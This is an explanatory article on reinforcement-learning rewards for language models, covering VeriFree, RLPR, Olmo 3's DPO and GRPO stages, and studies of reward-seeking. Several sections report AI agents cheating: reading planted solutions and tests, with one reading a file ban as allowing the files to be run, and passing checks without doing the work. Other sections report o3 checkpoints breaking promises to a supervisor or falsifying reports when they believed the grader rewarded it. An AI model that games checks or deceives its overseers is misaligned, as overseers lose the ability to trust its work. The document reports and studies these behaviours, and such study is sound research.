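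VeriFree also trains the policy to give the reference answer, in proportion to how likely that answer already was. Without this weighting, training could teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples, but the correct answer is six. An earlier method would push the policy fully towards answering "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree would barely do so.

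The researchers trained Qwen3 base models on 61,000 questions from many subjects. The table compares their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with that of models trained on verdicts from general-verifier.

| Model size | Before training | general-verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

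VeriFree did about as well as the runs with general-verifier, without using a second model. The comparison isn't exact, because the general-verifier runs also had penalties for incorrect formatting and for answers that differed in length from the reference.

Like exact match, VeriFree recognizes only the reference wording. If the policy, after sound reasoning, gives the reference answer "8 May 1945" a probability of 0.30 and "May 8th 1945" 0.65, the reward is 0.30, although the policy will be right 95% of the time. Adding other correct forms to the references improved results only slightly in a test on mathematics. Long answers are a more serious problem, because one unexpected word can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

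Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, remove this limit by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\pi_\theta(y^*_i\mid x,z,y^*_{<i})$$

If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies their product by five but raises their average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When the team used the product with references of any length, accuracy on the science benchmark TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

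Averaging word probabilities gives partial credit for words that are easy to predict. Suppose the reference is "8 May 1945" but the reasoning leads to 9 May 1945, and the model gives the reference's three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.99 and 0.99. The reward is 0.67, the same as the wrong date's shared-word F1. Sound reasoning might earn 0.98 and so still rank higher, but the gap shrinks when a long reference contains many predictable words and only one that matters.

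RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. As in RLP, the subtraction alone would cancel out under GRPO. Setting negative results to zero does change training, because all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely then gets the same score. Like DAPO, RLPR drops questions whose sampled answers get similar scores. Removing either step lowered accuracy by one to three points.

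To test the reward itself, the team had people judge eight answers to each of 50 general questions. They then measured AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.61 for a rule-based checker, 0.69 for general-verifier and about 0.90 for the probability reward. For a yes-or-no checker, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so the rule-based checker had a J of only about 0.22. The gap is large, although ties put yes-or-no checkers at a disadvantage on this measure.

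The difference after training was much smaller. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematics questions. Its average on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6% with RLPR and to 52.6% with a rule-based checker. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.3% with RLPR and 38.5% with the checker. Their own run of VeriFree on Qwen reached 49.4%, but VeriFree's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

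Both methods avoid using a judge that the policy could exploit, but they depend on the policy's own estimates of what is likely and need a reference answer. They could therefore replace an exact-match check on short factual answers, but not a rubric on open-ended advice.

### Agents that read the answer key

The argument for program checks is that they are hard to fool, but this depends on what the policy can do. A model that only writes text can't read or alter the checking program, but an agent that works on a computer might find the tests, copy a solution, or produce the result the program checks for without doing the task.

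*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often agents take such an opportunity. The researchers added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, where an agent completes programming and other computer work through text commands. A program recorded whether the agent accessed the solution or tests. The table shows the share of runs in which it did, under increasingly specific instructions.

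| Agent's model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

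The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but usually doesn't know which loopholes exist. In that column, between 11.8% and 59.8% of runs still accessed the files. Specific instructions worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files did not forbid running them.

These rates count access to the files, not tasks passed by cheating. The rates without an instruction are also hard to interpret, because the notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But the rates leave out every shortcut that the researchers didn't plant. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), agents told to look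 for shortcuts in 1,860 similar tasks passed the checks on 22% of the tasks without doing the work.

Roth and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any, but they found that agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. Those are the tasks where cheating would do the most damage in training, because if honest attempts almost always fail, the runs that copy the solution are the only ones in the group with a positive advantage.

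## Olmo 3: preference training followed by GRPO

A general-purpose assistant has to solve equations, write programs and give advice, and no single reward suits all these tasks. Developers therefore combine several rewards, and often several optimizers, but few publish enough detail to show what each contributes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The two main versions are Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through supervised training, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO.

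### Supervised training on checked answers

The 7-billion-parameter Think model was first trained on about 2.3 million examples, most of them mathematics and code. Stronger open models generated the answers, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B for mathematics, code and instructions with exact constraints, and DeepSeek-R1 for chat and safety. The team chose to imitate these models as an efficient way to give a small model strong reasoning.

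This stage has no reward, but programs helped choose its examples. The team kept answers to its new Python problems only if they passed a set of tests, and answers to precise instructions only if they met the constraints. A correctness check can therefore influence a model before reinforcement learning begins. After this stage, the model scored 94.4% on MATH, compared with 40.0% for the pre-trained model, although the test set-ups differed.

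### Preference pairs that nobody judged

When the researchers further trained a development version of Olmo 3 to imitate answers from Qwen3-32B, its average on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2. They suspect that these answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from.

Using the same answers in DPO improved the model. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that averaged 35.1. No person or program compared the two. This method, delta learning, raised the development version's average to 72.9. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 58.8% to 66.3%, but the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 79.7% to 75.2%. The final Think data set has 200,000 pairs.

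Labels based only on which model wrote an answer are sometimes wrong, but probably not often. On AIME 2025, the large Qwen model is right 71% of the time and the small one 15%. If their mistakes were independent, the large model alone would be right in 60% of pairs and the small one alone in 4%. In the remaining third or so of pairs, both would be right or both wrong, and the label would reflect something other than correctness.

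DPO may succeed where imitation fails because its loss depends only on how the two answers differ. If both Qwen models share a bad habit, it appears in both answers, so DPO does little to teach it, whereas imitation copies it.

DPO learns from every consistent difference between the two models, including irrelevant ones such as length. In a fifth of the pairs made this way for Instruct, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. The two models may also differ in values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model became stronger during supervised training and weaker during DPO. They could predict much of the change before training by comparing the model's internal activations on preferred and rejected answers.

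For Instruct, the team also had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. Despite the better judge and models, the resulting pairs did no better than those from the previous generation, OLMo 2, averaging 55.4 compared with 55.5. The average rose to 57.4 when the researchers made sure the pool included weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with delta learning raised it to 60.4. Razin and colleagues had found a similar effect in policy-gradient training, where a model learns slowly even from an accurate reward if that reward gives all answers nearly the same score.

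In tests with different amounts of data, scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 had not yet peaked. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs, which fits the earlier evidence that DPO over-optimizes.

### One optimizer, four kinds of reward

The last stage for Think used about 105,000 prompts in four groups.

| Task | Prompts | Reward |
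|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 if a program finds the answer equal to the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass (the team tried both) |
| General chat | 21,387 | A language model's rating from 0 to 1 |

Qwen3-32B scored the chat responses, using a reference answer where one existed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team also removed prompts that the model already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

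The optimizer is GRPO with most of DAPO's changes, including a more efficient form of dynamic sampling. Like Dr. GRPO, it doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation matters more when one run mixes several rewards. If half the answers to a mathematics problem are right, the right ones get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If the chat judge gives half the answers to another prompt 0.8 and the other half 0.7, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05. Ordinary GRPO would give +1 and −1 in both cases, whereas Olmo 3's version gives the mathematics answers ten times the weight of the chat answers. This limits the harm if the small difference in chat ratings is noise, but slows learning if the judge is right.

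Another correction accounts for the slightly different probabilities that the program generating the answers and the program training the model compute from the same weights. The team multiplies each token's loss by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, up to a fixed cap. If these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the factor is 1.2.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Think model after each stage.

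| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

DPO accounted for most of the gain in programming and chat, while GRPO accounted for all of the gain in following precise instructions, where a program can check every constraint. The team later extended GRPO from 750 to 2,300 steps for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Its score on IFBench rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, and performance had not leveled off.

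Even a reliable check can make answers worse if it is the only reward. When the researchers trained only on precise instructions, the AlpacaEval score fell as the IFEval score rose. The reward did not penalize a bad answer that met, say, a word limit. Training on all four kinds of task kept both scores high, which the researchers attribute partly to the chat judge. The model trained on the mix earned less reward on each kind of task than a model trained on that task alone, but it did at least as well on benchmarks. So the single-task models had probably learned some tricks that raised the reward without improving performance.

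But mixing didn't always preserve chat performance. During GRPO, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score rose from 23.3% to 57.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 69.7% to 59.8% on AlpacaEval.

### DPO as preparation for GRPO

To see whether both stages were necessary, the team ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with and without DPO first. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

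| Starting point | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Supervised model with DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The combined gain is nearly the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the model learns largely different things in each stage. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The team thinks DPO gives GRPO a better starting point because the DPO model solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts. GRPO can then make those occasional successes more frequent.

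Shorter answers also helped. An Instruct model trained on preference pairs with limited length differences scored lower before GRPO than one trained without the limit, but higher afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it is allowed to write during GRPO.

### PPO against DPO

Olmo 3's training uses DPO with preference data and GRPO with rewards that come mostly from checks. This division is common, which raises the question of whether the type of reward determines which optimizer to use. In 2024, two groups directly compared PPO and DPO on preference data.

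In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming, and PPO did better on all of them. They also argued that DPO can raise the probability of answers unlike any in its data, and later work on DPO over-optimization confirmed this weakness. PPO needed careful tuning, including large batches and normalized advantages, which may explain why other teams had found it no better than DPO.

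Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), with PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general tasks. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Ivison later worked on Olmo 3, whose team kept DPO and put much of its effort into the preference pairs.

In Olmo 3's own comparison, however, DPO alone averaged 72.7 and GRPO alone 71.9. The DPO stage was therefore more useful to this model, but this doesn't show that DPO is the better optimizer, because the data and the reward also differed. DPO learned from the answers of a much stronger model, while GRPO had only the policy's own answers and their scores.

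### The pairing is a choice

A developer can turn exact-match results into preference pairs for DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each training problem. A program compared the final answers with the reference, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution. The model trained on these pairs then wrote the solutions for the next round.

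Ordinary DPO can make a model less likely to write correct solutions. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution start out equally likely, and training makes the correct one half as likely and the incorrect one a twentieth as likely. The DPO loss falls because the correct solution is now ten times as likely as the incorrect one, even though the model writes it less often. Pang and colleagues prevented this by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the correct solution. One round raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPO, and four rounds raised it to 81.6%.

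Exact match has the same weakness under either optimizer. If all 30 solutions are wrong, preference training has no correct one to put in a pair, just as GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is wrong.

GRPO can also use rewards from a learned reward model or a language-model judge. DeepSeek-R1's last stage included two reward models, and about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's last Think stage were chat prompts, with responses rated by a language model. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model much larger than Olmo 3, released in December 2025. Rewards came from rules for reasoning and agent tasks, and from a language-model judge with rubrics for general requests.

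The Allen Institute changed optimizers within the OLMo 2 family but kept the same kind of reward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the smaller models used PPO with verifiable rewards, while the 32-billion-parameter model used GRPO and so no longer needed a reward model. A program already supplied the reward in both cases, so the reward model probably served to initialize PPO's value network.

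### What favors each pairing

DPO takes less compute than GRPO, which makes it the better choice wherever a fixed set of pairs is good enough. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a full set of DPO runs with different learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run, or at most about 1,150 GPU-hours each, not counting the work of writing the pairs. The later extension of GRPO took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The team estimates that generating answers took about five times as much compute as training on them for this model, and 14 times as much for the smaller one.

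GRPO and PPO also need a scorer that can keep up with new answers. A program or a language model can score hundreds of thousands of answers quickly enough, but people can't. A developer who has human comparisons must either train a reward model on them first or use them directly in DPO. Repeated rounds of DPO, as in Pang's experiment, are a compromise because scoring happens in batches between rounds.

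The choice between PPO and GRPO depends more on whether a value network can learn to predict reward well. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a perfect value network gives each token an advantage equal to how much it changes the chance of success. If a step raises that chance from 30% to 50%, its advantage is +0.2. GRPO can't credit individual steps this way, so PPO is more attractive when progress is easy to judge partway through.

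DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the number of mislabeled examples stays the same however long training lasts. The model can still drift towards answers outside that data, but training adds no new scoring errors. PPO and GRPO score new answers throughout training, and each one is another chance to find an error in the scorer. A noisy score therefore favors DPO or a short run, like DeepSeek's with its preference reward, while a reliable check makes a long GRPO run worth the compute.

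### Does training teach a model to follow the grader?

A model can earn a perfect score by doing the task or by working out what the grader rewards, and the two can look identical in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports a way to tell them apart. The team comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related risks. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

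Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees it could cheat on a set of software tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. Meinke, a co-author of the study, calls this reward-seeking without reward hacking. Conversely, a simulated boat that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well when it expects oversight and badly when it doesn't.

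The researchers changed a model's beliefs to test whether its behavior would change too. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, which described only what the grader and the users liked, not how AI models behaved.

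The documents need to name two parties with opposite preferences. If they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same style. OpenAI adds that the documents might simply make the style more salient.

With R₁ as the rate at which the first copy uses a style that its grader prefers, and R₂ as the rate at which the second copy uses that same style although its grader dislikes it, the measure is

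$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. To validate the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on all four tests for the grader and leadership versions. The version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the tests.

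The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three coding styles and tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

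A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

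| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. But part of this difference comes from how the early checkpoint responded to the documents in general. Both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below the original level, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length.

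The study measures behavior, not how much a model reasons about its grader. Earlier work on the same o3 run found that such reasoning increased with training, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. The evidence that reward-seeking rose is fairly strong, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show which of o3's rewards was responsible.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

The Allen Institute published checkpoints from before and after GRPO, so outsiders could look for the same effect. vigji (2026) did so during a course in AI safety research and reported on 4 December, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, that the effect did not replicate. vigji again used synthetic documents to teach the model what its grader and another party prefer, then compared checkpoints. The code, documents and results are public.

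The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the result. Højmark and colleagues followed four checkpoints through a run without safety training, while vigji compared Olmo 3 before and after its last training stage. Before that stage, Olmo 3 had already been through supervised training and DPO, and the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model included about 90,000 safety examples. The last stage rewarded good chat answers as well as correct ones.

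The fine-tuning also differed, because vigji published adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas the o3 experiments changed all the weights. That alone is a weak explanation, since the Apollo and OpenAI team also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and found large effects. Another possible explanation is that Olmo 3 has a less definite concept of a grader. The method works only if the documents match a concept the model already has, and Højmark and colleagues expect that concept to be sharper in more capable models.

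Two days after vigji's post, Meinke wrote that models are now quite generally reward-seeking. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that training on verifiable rewards automatically makes them so, though one failed replication on a much smaller model is weak evidence about the largest ones.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training did change how often the model remarks that it is being evaluated. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the model almost never made such remarks during pre-training. They became much more common with supervised training, nearly disappeared with DPO and returned with reinforcement learning. They roughly doubled during the three extra weeks of GRPO on the 32-billion-parameter model. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without siding with its grader.
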